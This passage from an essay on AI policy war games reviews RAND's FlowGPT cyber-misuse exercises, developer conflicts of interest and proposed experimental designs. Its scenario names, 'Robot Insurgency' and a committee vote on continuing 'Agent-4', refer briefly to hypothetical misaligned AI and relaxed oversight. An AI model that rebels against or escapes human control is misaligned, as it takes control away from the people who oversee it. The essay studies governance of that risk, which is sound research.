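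*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which the problem had little to do with a foreign rival. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded a frontier model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks.

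The ministers had no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on voluntary assessments by the developer, which had an interest in making the risks look small. The ministers also had their own reason to accept a reassuring report, because acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. The Pentagon has a similar conflict of interest when the official responsible for adopting AI quickly also oversees the people who check it.

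In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Strict limits on FlowGPT would now do less good, because criminals could use the other model. A developer could make the same argument under a competitor clause. The officials still wanted an independent capacity to evaluate AI systems, agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency, and regular information from developers. They also realised that public funding and government contracts would give them leverage to demand that information.

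Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent part of the crisis debating whether the situation counted as a crisis. This is a practical argument for agreeing on thresholds in advance, whether or not the exercise predicted anyone's behaviour correctly. Players also saw the crisis as a chance to create lasting institutions while money and political support were available. An emergency could therefore strengthen oversight, but a two-hour or half-day exercise doesn't test whether a new institution would keep its funding after the public lost interest.

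### Getting measurements from exercises

Girven describes the RAND exercises as "a growing empirical base" for understanding how people make decisions about AGI, and they could become one. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, but the Robot Insurgency report covers only four. Reports of what players discussed are useful for finding overlooked problems, such as the need for a back channel to China. To estimate how often people relax oversight, researchers would also need to publish how many groups faced that choice and what each group decided.

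RAND invited people it knew to be interested in AI policy, along with others they recommended, and the invitees had to be willing to spend two hours on the subject, so its players were not a random sample of officials either. A president's real advisers might include a general who has never thought about misalignment and a political aide who is worried about the next election. Such advisers might be more willing than the experts to skip a test, or more frightened by AI, and the existing exercises do not show which.

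Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a tool that quickly identifies the attacker. Comparing those runs with runs that lack the tool could show whether better information changes decisions. The same method would work for the vote on Agent-4. Researchers could show many groups the same evidence, but tell half the groups that the rival is two months behind and the other half that it is a year behind. Each player would vote privately before and after the discussion.

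With 50 groups in each half, researchers would probably notice if the share that voted to continue fell from 60% to 30%. That would take 100 sessions, fewer than RAND has already run. Researchers could also offer some groups a third option, a fixed four-week pause with a list of tests to complete. If many groups chose it, the two sides on the fictional committee may have been closer to agreement than their votes suggested.
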